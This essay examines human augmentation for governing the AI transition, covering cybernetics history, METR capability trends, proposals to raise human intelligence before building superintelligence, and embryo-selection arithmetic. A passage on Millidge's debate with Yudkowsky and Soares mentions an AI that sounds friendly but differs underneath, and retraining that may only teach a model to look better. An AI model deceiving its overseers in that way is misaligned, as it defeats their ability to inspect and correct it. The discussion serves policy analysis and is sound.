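# Human augmentation as a way to improve collective governance during the AI transition

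## What human augmentation is and how it could affect government

Human augmentation is any biological, device-based or software method of improving the mental abilities of a person or group. Examples include a drug that keeps an official alert, an electrode in the cortex, the selection of embryos whose genes predict high intelligence, and a program that helps a committee find wording all its members can accept. Some researchers hope these methods could help people govern during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed people at most mental work.

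Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Nobody has yet shown how to align a superintelligence, and in the meantime governments have to decide who may build which systems, how fast, and who will inspect them. These decisions fall to legislators and civil servants who have many other duties and mostly did not train in computer science.

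### Enhancement and intellectual augmentation

Philosophers often use the word "enhancement" more narrowly. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) apply it to a technological intervention that either improves some part of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability that normal people lack. A COVID-19 vaccine qualifies because it confers an immunity that people don't ordinarily have. A pocket calculator arguably doesn't, because it does the arithmetic for users and leaves them no better at it afterwards.

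Many of the AI tools now available to decision-makers are more like the calculator than the vaccine. Erler and Müller therefore add a broader category, "intellectual augmentation", which covers any improvement in decision-making or mental performance, whether or not the person's own functioning has changed. It includes both a headset that stimulates the brain to sharpen attention and one that only alerts the wearer when attention drifts.

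The border between the two categories is disputed. According to the extended mind thesis, which the philosopher Andy Clark helped to originate, an external resource can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult, and more or less automatically believed. On that view, an official's AI adviser could be part of the official's mind. Erler and Müller regard the thesis as controversial, and the practical differences between the categories matter more for government. Biological enhancement, which changes the brain itself through genes, drugs or stimulation, still works in a meeting where phones are banned. Software stops helping when the supplier withdraws it, and Erler and Müller warn that a supplier may tune the software's advice to suit its own business. But a ministry can give software to thousands of staff within months and take it back if it disappoints, which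 is impossible with genetic changes.

People who hand their reasoning to a machine may also lose the ability to reason through lack of practice. Erler and Müller think this depends on the machine's design, because an adviser that questions its users Socratically exercises their reasoning, while one that gives ready-made answers does not. Since this loss is possible, we can learn little about people's ability without a tool from a study that measures their performance with it.

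Their account is about individuals, but governments decide in cabinets, committees and parliaments. The wider definition of augmentation given at the start therefore includes methods that improve how a group works without making any one member smarter.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The hope that augmentation might rescue government is older than most of the technology. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who studied control in animals and machines, thought that people had built a civilization they did not understand and that was getting out of hand. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) quickly rejected the obvious remedy of looking for a Napoleon or an Archimedes, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and none over 200.

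IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread in a population, of 15 points. A score of 150 is therefore 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts roughly one person in 2,300 above it. The same curve puts about one person in 76 billion above 200, and far fewer people than that are alive. So the emptiness that impressed Ashby comes partly from the scale, which ranks people against one another instead of measuring intellect as a ruler measures height.

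Ashby's conclusion holds despite this quibble. He observed that the Romans might have bred stronger slaves, but the great gain in physical power came when Watt used sources outside the human body. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower but supplies only a tenth of one himself. Ashby calculated that amplifying intellect by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million. The figure is rhetorical, but the argument behind it is a serious case for building machines rather than breeding or selecting for intelligence.

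Ashby's amplifier rests on the idea that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones. Any random source can generate the candidates, so the hard part is selecting among them. A person can get more selection done than he does himself by working in two stages. Suppose he chooses between two plumbers, a selection of one bit (a single choice between two equal alternatives). His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, and so does most of the selecting. Ashby wanted to apply this method to society. The planners would name their conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a machine coupled to the economy would reject one arrangement after another until the conditions held. He had a small working model, the Homeostat, which searched through some 300,000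 random settings until four needles came to rest at the centre.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) uses an everyday example to calculate how much a thermostat amplifies its maker's effort. A water bath that needs correcting 100 times a day needs 36,500 one-bit corrections in a year. If making the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the maker has amplified his effort about 36 times. Ashby conceded that a theoretician would see no true amplification, because the thermostat draws information from its surroundings much as a crane draws energy from coal, but the user can ignore this point. Ashby then asked whether people might build a regulator of more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society.

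Ashby's method is harder to apply to government than to a thermostat, for two reasons. First, he thought the aims of social policy were often simple enough, but much of politics is disagreement about those aims, and his machine can't start until they are settled. Second, the machine works by trial and error. This is harmless when a failed trial only moves a needle the wrong way, but an economy or an AI policy that passes through a long series of rejected states may do damage that no later state repairs.

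In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers work together. He had logged his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then saw what they showed in a few seconds. He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Taken at face value, the figure implies that a machine that did all the preparation would let him finish the same thinking in 15 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as fast, with no change to his brain. Licklider also noticed that his choice of problems had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual capability, a constraint that is also familiar in government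 departments.

Under Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He thought machines alone would probably dominate thinking eventually, and that the partnership would last only until then. An Air Force study group's estimate implied about 15 years of use, but Licklider allowed that it might be 10 or 500. Using augmentation to help govern the AI transition would mean using what is left of that period.

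In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and derive solutions. He included diplomats and executives among the people to be helped. He feared that human problems were becoming more urgent and that their complexity was growing faster than population or output. He sorted the means of augmentation into artifacts, language, methodology and training, and urged designers to improve them together, since a new machine is worthwhile only when people learn new ways of working with it.

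Engelbart also thought it unlikely that a person's intellectual effectiveness was "intelligence limited", which bears directly on the choice between biology and software. If he was right, a minister who gained 15 IQ points would see only part of the benefit, because they would still be working from a badly organised file, under a procedure designed for slower business. He reached this view by analysing how people solve problems, but offered no measurement of it. It may be true of running a department but not of the hardest technical questions about AI, where nobody yet has a procedure to improve.

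### Five tasks of governing

Governance capacity is how well a public body or a group of states can notice a problem, judge the options, agree, act and correct its mistakes. Political scientists divide it up in several ways. The Hertie School's *New book co-edited by Kai Wegrich examines modern state challenges* lists the four administrative capacities used in the book as delivery, regulatory, coordination and analytical. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a survey of the literature, concludes that the field still lacks a common definition and a common measure. The five tasks above are therefore a convenient way to divide the subject, though they fit the four capacities fairly well.

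Noticing and judging are both part of analytical capacity. A government notices a problem when, for example, its testing institute discovers before release that a new model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. It judges when officials work out whether requiring a licence for the largest training runs would prevent more harm than it would cause by shutting out small firms. Of the tasks of government, judging is closest to what intelligence tests and forecasting contests measure, so the most direct case for a method that raises test scores is that it would improve judging.

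Reaching agreement is a coordination problem. Two states may each prefer a joint limit on training powerful AI to a race, yet fail to agree on one because neither can verify that the other would comply. Smarter negotiators or AI coordination tools might find a way to verify compliance, but they would help less if one state simply wanted to win.

Delivery and regulation require a government to act. An AI regulator, for example, acts when its inspectors enter a developer's premises, read the records and enforce the rules against any violations they find. The review *Is Administrative Capacity a Useful Concept?* quotes the sociologist Michael Mann, who calls the ability to do this infrastructural power, "the capacity of the state to actually penetrate society" and carry out political decisions there. Joel Migdal's definition, in the same review, adds the capacity to extract and use resources.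 A regulator with no right of entry and no budget has very little of either capacity, even if its staff are brilliant.

Ashby would have put correction first, since his regulators work by rejecting states that fail, though it isn't listed separately among the four capacities. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and better training methods then let models below that threshold do the same things. Someone has to notice that the law no longer covers all the models it was meant to cover, and the legislature has to change the threshold. This can take years even when everyone agrees.

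### The strain in 2026

How long a legislature can take to respond depends on how fast AI models change. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. By May the best models had reached the limit of the test, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. This makes noticing further change particularly difficult, because the trend was still continuing when the models reached that limit.

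Legislation has moved more slowly. A European Union law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. The earlier of those dates is 493 days after the law took effect. If METR's trend continued over that period, the task length it measures would grow nearly sixfold at the slower rate and about 46-fold at the faster. This extrapolation is crude, and a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous. But even at the slower rate, the systems in use when the duties begin may differ considerably from those that existed when the law was written.

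Governments can act quickly when they ask for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Because the accord is voluntary, the signatories avoided the slow process of agreeing on a statute, but a regulator has little to enforce.

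### From a better mind to a better decision

The case for augmentation as an aid to government rests on a chain of four links:

1. A method improves some mental ability.
2. The right people adopt it.
3. Their decisions improve.
4. Institutions act on those decisions.

The whole chain fails if any one link fails. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chain would hold about one time in four. These figures are only illustrative, and the links are not independent, since a tool that plainly works will find users more easily. Even so, showing that ability improves and assuming that the other links hold leaves most of the case unproven.

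Apparent improvements from augmentation can be illusory. Erler and Müller discuss headbands that record electrical activity from the scalp, which some Chinese schools tried out to monitor pupils' attention. Critics question whether such devices measure attention reliably. Even if pupils did concentrate better, Erler and Müller point out, the cause might be that they knew someone was watching. Only a comparison with pupils wearing sham headbands could show whether the device itself helped, and tests of a drug or an implant for officials need the same kind of control.

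Adoption depends on who needs to use a method. For a question of AI policy, that might be a few dozen ministers, regulators and advisers, or several million voters, and a method that suits one group may be useless for the other. The order in which groups adopt a method also matters. If engineers at AI companies adopt it years before the officials who oversee them, it may speed up AI development more than oversight.

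How well a group makes decisions depends on more than the ability of its members. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, review evidence that some groups do better than others across many kinds of task, and that this general ability is not strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of their members. It is more closely correlated with how sensitive members are to one another and how evenly they share speaking time. A committee might therefore gain little from enhancing one member, especially if that member then talked more. Software that aims to improve the discussion itself avoids part of this problem, because it does not have to raise anyone's ability first.

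Institutional action is the link that augmentation affects least directly. A minister may receive an excellent forecast and set it aside because an election is near, or accept it and find that no agency has the power to act on it. Timing also matters at every link. Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will surpass people, but a child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen for its genes will not turn 18 until 2045, and people that young rarely set government policy.

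## The proposal to raise human intelligence before building superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence to be lethal want to delay building it until humans are intelligent enough to do so safely. They would stop the most advanced AI development, use biology to raise people's intelligence well above the present human range, and leave it to those people to solve alignment and design the laws and treaties that keep everyone safe in the meantime.

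The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argued for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an article on the book's website, they call enhancement the most promising of several paths humanity could take after a halt. They are unsure it would work, but think it deserves far more money and study than it gets.

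Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they were close to making gold and had no way of telling that they weren't. In most sciences such overconfidence does little harm, because experiments eventually correct it. With superintelligence, they think, the first serious mistake could kill everyone. They don't expect AI to solve the problem for us, since an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They point instead to Einstein, who reached general relativity by thinking hard about very little evidence. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might expect an idea to work only when it would.

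The proposal is based on an extrapolation from a few remarkable people, and even they are mixed evidence. Despite his genius, Einstein could not always tell which of his ideas would work, and he spent his last decades on a unified field theory that failed.

The argument that augmentation would improve government is shorter. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page on the same website, says that writing policies, treaties, professional rules and social norms is difficult, and that smarter people would have a better chance of doing it well. This is plausible for drafting and for judging options, but less so for getting rival states to sign treaties. Neither page offers empirical evidence on whether more able people make better political decisions at all.

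Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt comes first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and could not do it in a race against companies building unaligned systems. They add that anyone who rejects enhancement can still support a halt and argue about the rest later.

### Seven standard deviations

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt and promotes genetic technology for prospective parents, has set the most ambitious target. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he proposes creating many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the average. He estimates that one person in a billion reaches six standard deviations and one in a trillion reaches seven. At those rates, about eight people now alive would reach six, and probably nobody would reach seven. He chose seven because he thinks creating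 artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad problem-solving ability of a person, raises philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. He would go no further because each additional change to the way humans are made adds risk.

The target of 205 is imprecise because IQ scores rank people against each other, and nobody is at that level to rank. It also goes well beyond what Benson-Tilsen elsewhere calls strong amplification, a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points. A 50-point gain would take an average child to 150, and only a child who would otherwise have reached 155 would get to 205.

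Some readers of *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) suggested that a small gain in intelligence for everyone might be cheaper than producing a few extraordinary minds. The piece is Benson-Tilsen's appeal to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One reader claimed that removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was worth doing, but replied that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated, and that humanity is short of good ideas, which come disproportionately from very clever people. Another reader thought the world was shorter of people to carry out the ideas it already has. This second objection has some force for government, because a regulator needs hundreds of competent inspectors as well as someone brilliant to design the inspection.

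The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn now backs research of this kind. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his grants, opened a 2026 round on Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment with a budget of $2 million to $4 million, for technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on its use. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expects to announce its recommendations, which Benson-Tilsen will help make, by the end of November. The budget is small even for this fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million for the previous year's round.

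The fund justifies the round by saying that enhancement could help humans keep pace with AI. Under this plan, unlike under a halt, companies continue to improve AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to run out of time if that happens.

### The reversal test

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen gives his reasons for thinking that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower existential risk, by which he mainly means the risk that AI kills everyone. His quickest argument applies the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose status quo bias. Under this test, someone who objects to raising a quantity, such as human intelligence, must also say whether lowering it would be an improvement. If they object to that too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and they need to explain that coincidence.

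Benson-Tilsen's version has three steps:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one for reducing that risk.
3. So raising intelligence would probably reduce it.

He admits that this is no proof, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects the arguments against his own position, gives a reason why the present level of intelligence might be special. Schools, courts, customs and regulators have all adapted to people as they are. A rapid change could disrupt whatever ability society now has to control dangerous technology, much as a sudden change of climate harms a well-adapted species whether it brings heat or cold. Countries might also quarrel over enhancement itself, leaving less attention for an agreement on AI. These arguments don't apply to a gain spread over several generations,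 but a gain that slow would probably come too late to affect the AI transition.

The first step of the reversal test is also weaker than it looks. A less intelligent humanity would presumably have taken longer to invent computers and would now take longer to invent superintelligence. It would also be worse at alignment and regulation, so the effect on risk depends on which of these activities would slow down most. Benson-Tilsen answers "No" without settling which, and until someone does, we can't use the reversal test to determine whether enhancement is safe.

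### Which research enhancement would speed up

A more substantial argument in the first essay is that good outcomes take more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is easier than getting useful power from it. Benson-Tilsen thinks the same is true of AI, so more ideas should help people who want a good outcome more than people who only want to build something powerful. The advantage should be greatest where there is only one attempt. People who want powerful AI of any kind can learn from a failure and try again, but those who need it to be safe may not survive their first failure, so they have to rely on theory. He thinks government is similar, since a country can't try a hundred constitutions to see which has worked best after a century.

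Even if Benson-Tilsen is right that safety needs more ideas, having more ideas may not bring safety first. If dangerous AI is ten years of work away and alignment is twenty, doubling the speed of both leaves them five and ten years away. Dangerous AI still arrives first, and legislators have five years to prevent it instead of ten. Benson-Tilsen makes this point himself in the second essay, and adds several reasons to fear that dangerous AI would speed up more than alignment.

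He distinguishes two kinds of research on making AI more capable. "Red" research scales up proven ideas in expensive training runs, while "Blue" research looks for new ideas. Enhancement would directly help Blue research most, because it is short of difficult ideas. Blue research is also the kind that governments find hardest to control, because a few theorists can work on ordinary computers, whereas a large data centre needs chips, electricity and cooling that an inspector can detect. Red research would gain less from each clever recruit, but it has the money and prestige to attract more of them.

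Regulation depends much less on new ideas. People already know how to explain the danger to legislators and voters, but doing so takes a lot of work. Their audience needs time to absorb an alarming claim and decide what to think of it. Policymakers then have to negotiate while handling other business and facing opposition from lobbyists. Most of the adults who need persuading would not be enhanced, so they would go through this process no faster than before.

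Enhancement could speed up the development of a dangerous AI system more than it speeds up a treaty to prevent it. Suppose each is ten years away, ideas account for 80 per cent of the time the system needs but only 20 per cent of the time the treaty needs, and enhancement makes people produce ideas three times as fast. The system would then take 4.7 years and the treaty 8.7, so the system would arrive four years before the treaty. The percentages are invented, but the system would arrive first whenever ideas make up a larger share of its time than of the treaty's. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the effect could also be abrupt, as with tax evasion or pirated films, where the authorities may cope until there is more evasion than they can handle and then lose control.

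Alignment research is short of ideas, so it ought to benefit from higher human intelligence, but Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to think that capabilities research would benefit more. Engineers trying to make AI more capable can test many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. In alignment, the most important problems may not appear until the dangerous system exists, and newcomers have to understand why earlier approaches failed before they can do anything useful. The work also requires patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, none of which closely follows IQ. Many moderately clever recruits would therefore help the engineers a good deal but do very little for alignment, which needs extremely clever ones.

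Proponents differ on who would receive the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen assumes it would be open to anyone, because he thinks restricting access would be unworkable and ethically fraught. Yudkowsky and Soares envision a selected team of visibly altruistic people working in a carefully designed institution. A selected team would keep most of the new talent from going to AI companies, but it would give a small group great power. Someone would also have to choose the members, and if the method worked on embryos, that choice would come years before anyone could know what they would be like as adults.

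In the first essay, Benson-Tilsen replies that if society leads its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem which may take more brainpower to solve. He gives the same answer to people who say that the world needs wisdom more than intelligence, since good judgement and persuading others of better values are also difficult mental work. This may be right in the long run, but it gets the order of events wrong for the AI transition. The objection was that the new talent would go to the AI companies before it could reform society.

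The argument therefore looks much stronger after a halt than before one. If the law already forbids large training runs and states enforce it, people who come up with ideas faster can't so easily turn them into a dangerous system. But exploratory research would continue in private, and enhanced people would be better at it.

### What cleverer AI researchers would believe

Cleverer people might not want to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood, sees the first thousand cases of a new disease, and knows at once how frightened to be and how soon. He thinks an AI researcher with the same feeling for how a machine might improve itself would see that the project was lethal. Clever people can deceive themselves, particularly when their salaries depend on it, but he thinks this is harder when understanding a danger makes it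 vivid. For example, anyone who understands infection will pull their arm away from a needle that has just been in an HIV patient, even though they can't see the virus.

He also expects enhanced people to influence the researchers who were not enhanced. Those researchers can now tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology. That would be harder if many people who were clearly more capable, and who knew more about AI, almost all told them to stop. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, the promise that AI will cure them would be a weaker excuse for taking the risk.

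A reader of the second essay pointed out that the world already has many very intelligent people. The first estimate was that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Others in the discussion questioned that figure, and later estimates ranged from one million to 7.5 million. Almost none of these people are working to reduce the danger from AI, years after the warnings became public. The reader concluded that intelligence may add little to strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. The argument isn't decisive, because people with an IQ of 205 may differ from people with an IQ of 145, and a brilliant surgeon may have good reasons to stay in surgery. Still, it is based on observing real people, while the opposing prediction is about people who don't exist.

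Benson-Tilsen raises further doubts. Expensive AI research has kept attracting recruits despite the warnings, so enhanced children who grew up hearing about both the dangers and the salaries might well join it for the money. Parents who accept a controversial technology early may be more inclined than others to ignore rules and to raise their children to do the same. People who have always been cleverer than everyone around them may also stop listening to advice.

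A more basic difficulty is that Benson-Tilsen's argument can reassure only people who already agree with him about AI. He expects enhanced researchers to conclude that AGI is lethal because he is sure that it is. Someone who puts the danger at one in ten would expect them to reach the same estimate, and some of them would build AGI anyway.

### Whether enhanced people would be easier to align than AI

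Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that we could trust enhanced people. In an essay on what he calls the biosingularity, he imagines a programme on the scale of today's spending on data centres. At roughly $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million enhanced people annually, possibly with IQs of 300 or more. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so they would have to care about everyone else, just as a superintelligent AI would have to. Millidge thinks this would be harder to ensure in people than in machines.

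Humans have innate drives for power, status and self-preservation, and some intelligent people are sociopaths who plan elaborate betrayals. An AI developer can inspect a model's written reasoning, choose its training data, stop it, restore an earlier version and test a thousand copies, none of which is possible with a person. Genes offer only crude control over character, and a genetic experiment takes about twenty years to give a result. A developer who aligns one AI can copy it exactly, but each enhanced child would be different. Millidge also asks what anyone could decently do if a tenth of the children turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, since there is no acceptable human equivalent of retraining a faulty model.

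Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would still have ordinary human brains and emotions. The most intelligent people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and there is no obvious reason those motives would disappear in people who were somewhat more intelligent. By contrast, they think an AI that sounds friendly may be nothing like a person underneath. They accept that a group with the power to create superintelligence might abuse it, but think this risk is manageable if the group's members are visibly kind from the start and gain intelligence slowly.

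The two sides are partly discussing different groups of people. The reply is convincing for a few hundred researchers slightly smarter than Einstein, since we have long experience of living with geniuses and some idea of how to restrain them. It is much less convincing for ten million people a year with IQs of 300. We have no experience of such minds and no genetic data on them, so Millidge is right that we'd be guessing. Benson-Tilsen's target of many people with IQs of 205 falls somewhere between these cases.

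Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Millidge about values. Millidge thinks that the values we most want to pass on are largely cultural, that people transmit them through language, and that language models have already learned them well. If so, an ordinary human brain is a smaller advantage than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. They doubt that a machine is kind just because it can describe kindness, and if they are right, inspecting and retraining a model may only teach it to look better.

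His point about copying also applies to faults, since a company that copies an aligned AI copies its hidden faults too, and these may appear in every copy at once. Different people tend to fail in different ways, so some can catch the others' mistakes. Benson-Tilsen warns that the first enhanced generation might lose this protection if its members formed a close community, shared the same opinions and stopped criticising one another.

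### Whether there is enough time

Many critics think enhanced people would arrive too late for any of this to matter. A comment under the second essay, apparently by Benson-Tilsen, suggests that researchers with $200 million to $1 billion might develop a strong genetic method in five to ten years. That budget is 50 to 500 times what Tallinn's round offers. Millidge estimates that it would take 15 to 30 years before anyone could use such methods on a large scale. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up and become useful researchers or officials.

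AI forecasts differ even more widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, which would fall short of superintelligence but might speed up its arrival. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100.

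The table starts the clock in 2026, ignores pregnancy, and shows how many years AI would have to wait for the first enhanced adults.

| Years to develop the method | Years to grow up | First adults | Wait if AI is due in 2028 | Wait if due in 2032 | Wait if due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2051 | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 2061 | 33 | 29 | 11 |
| 30 | 25 | 2081 | 53 | 49 | 31 |

Even with the slowest AI forecast and the fastest biology, enhanced adults would be ready a year too late, with all their work still to do. A ten-year pause would move the 2032 forecast to 2042, nine years before the first enhanced adults could be ready in 2051. A thirty-year pause would move it to 2062, which would give them eleven years to work on the most favourable assumptions and one year on the middle ones. On the least favourable assumptions, they would still be children. A ban on large training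 runs might also delay AI by less than the length of the ban, because exploratory research would continue.

Benson-Tilsen answers, first, that nobody should be more than 80 per cent sure that AGI will arrive within fifteen years. Second, he regards a pause as the top priority but says humanity would need a way out of it, which enhancement would provide. Even someone who expects AGI fairly soon should therefore want that way out in 40 years rather than 50. He guesses that getting it ten years earlier would cut existential risk by about a percentage point.

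The guess is reasonable on its own assumptions. If uncontrolled AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance of avoiding it is 1.5 per cent over 40 years and 0.5 per cent over 50, a difference of about one percentage point. At 5 per cent a year, the chances are 12.9 and 7.7 per cent, a difference of about five points. A pause makes the same ten years matter more. If the first twenty years were completely safe and the 5 per cent annual risk began afterwards, the chances would be 35.8 and 21.5 per cent, a difference of over fourteen points.

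These figures are calculated as if enhancement were certain to end the danger as soon as it became available. If it had a one-in-four chance of doing so, the gain would be a quarter as large. The figures also depend on the assumption that money spent now would bring the method forward by ten years, which nobody has shown. Even so, a small chance of preventing extinction can justify a few million dollars of research, though not relying on enhancement to govern an AI transition that may be over before the first of these children leaves school.

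A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen dismisses most of the candidates as too weak, and thinks that editing the genes of adult brain cells might add two or three standard deviations at best. Brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a human brain, simulate it on a computer and then improve the software, has no such limit, but he distrusts it for four reasons. Researchers know something about what neurons do in under a second, but little about the slower processes that thinking also needs. Testing whether the whole emulation worked would be extremely expensive. Partial success might be a major step towards AGI, because a mind in a computer isn't limited by the size of a skull. Finally, a project meant to be safer than AI could produce an AI with a damaged human mind. The copy might not keep its owner's values, because the deep brain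 structures that matter most to values are especially varied and hard to model, and engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work.

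## Embryo selection and gene editing for intelligence

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, can already pay a company to predict the intelligence of their embryos and choose which one to transfer to the womb. Embryo selection lets parents choose among chance combinations of their own genes without changing any DNA, so it rarely yields a child far outside the range they might have had anyway. Gene editing could go further because it introduces new genetic variants into the embryo or the cells that produce it, but nobody yet knows how to make enough changes safely.

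### How a polygenic score works

Clinics have tested embryos for abnormal chromosomes and single harmful mutations for over two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Intelligence needs a different kind of test, because thousands of genetic variants affect it and nearly all of them have tiny effects. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding these effects together. Researchers build and use one as follows:

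1. They collect DNA and cognitive test results from hundreds of thousands of people and measure how strongly each common variant goes with higher results. Geneticists call this a genome-wide association study.
2. They turn the strength of each association into a weight.
3. They count how many copies of each variant a new person carries (none, one or two), multiply each count by its weight, and add up the results.
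4. They compare the scores with the test results of people outside the original study. The square of the correlation between the two is the share of the variance that the score explains.
5. For embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each one, calculates the scores and ranks them.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues built a score of this kind from data on 234,569 people. It explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. Their score for height, a trait that is much easier to measure, explained 24.3 per cent.

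### The gain from choosing the best embryo

Suppose a couple has *n* embryos and picks the one with the highest score. Its expected advantage in IQ over an average sibling is approximately

gain = *k* × *r* × 15 / √2

Here *k* is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the average. *r* is the score's correlation with IQ, and 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less than strangers do, and the variance of the score among one couple's embryos is half its variance in the population.

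With 10 embryos, *k* is 1.54. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variance, *r* is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. The gain is then 1.54 × 0.35 × 15 / 1.41, or about 5.7 points. The table applies the same formula to other scores and numbers of embryos.

| Variance explained | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 12% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
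| 14% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

The benefit of adding more embryos diminishes quickly. Selecting from ten times as many embryos raises the gain in intelligence by only about 60 per cent, while using a polygenic score that explains four times as much variance doubles it.

The formula also accounts for most of the disagreement between published estimates. Karavani and colleagues simulated the children of randomly matched couples and found a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, close to the first row. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, assumed that a score built from common variants could explain at most 14 per cent between siblings, and calculated a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo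 Selection For Intelligence*, assumed that a perfected score might explain 33 per cent and reached an upper bound of 9 points. They all agree on how selection works but disagree about how much of the difference between two siblings a score can predict.

### Why parents would usually get less

A score built from data on unrelated people reflects more than the effects of a person's own genes. If a variant happens to be more common in prosperous families, and their children do well in tests because of that prosperity, the variant will receive a positive weight even if it has no effect on test results. Such a weight helps predict differences between unrelated people but not between siblings, who grow up in the same home. Researchers have found this inflation most often in scores for cognitive traits, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*,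 a study of twins. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, a paper on regulation, notes that scores are also less accurate in populations unlike the one that supplied the data.

Some invented but plausible figures illustrate how quickly the gain in the worked example can shrink. If the correlation is a quarter lower between siblings than between strangers, the gain falls from 5.7 points to 4.2. A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos instead of ten, which reduces it to 3.2. If the parents' ancestry also differs from that of the people in the original study, and the correlation falls to 60 per cent of its former value, 1.9 points remain. The gain shrinks further as women age, because more of their embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. Karavani and colleagues cite evidence that the share is 35 per cent at age 35 and 60 per cent at 40. The embryo with the best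 score may also fail to implant.

Most parents will care about more than intelligence, and selecting for other traits as well reduces the gain in IQ. Karavani and colleagues show that giving equal weight to *T* unrelated traits divides the gain in each by √*T*. Parents who give intelligence the same weight as three other unrelated traits get half the IQ gain they would get by selecting for intelligence alone.

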